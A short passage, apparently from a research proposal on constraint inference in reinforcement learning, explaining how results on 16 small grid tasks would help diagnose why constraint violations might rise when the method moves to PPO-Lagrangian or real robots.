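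If a claim fails, the 16 small tasks can help explain why. If violations rise only when PPO-Lagrangian replaces the exact solver, and the control's violations rise just as much, grids would still be a good test of constraint inference, but not of the complete method. If violations rise with the four obstacles under both solvers, a grid with a more complicated constraint would have revealed the problem. If none of the four factors has much effect but the robots still fail, the cause is probably something the small tasks leave out, such as real-valued actions or the coordination of joints. The real-valued versions of the small tasks would help separate these two explanations.
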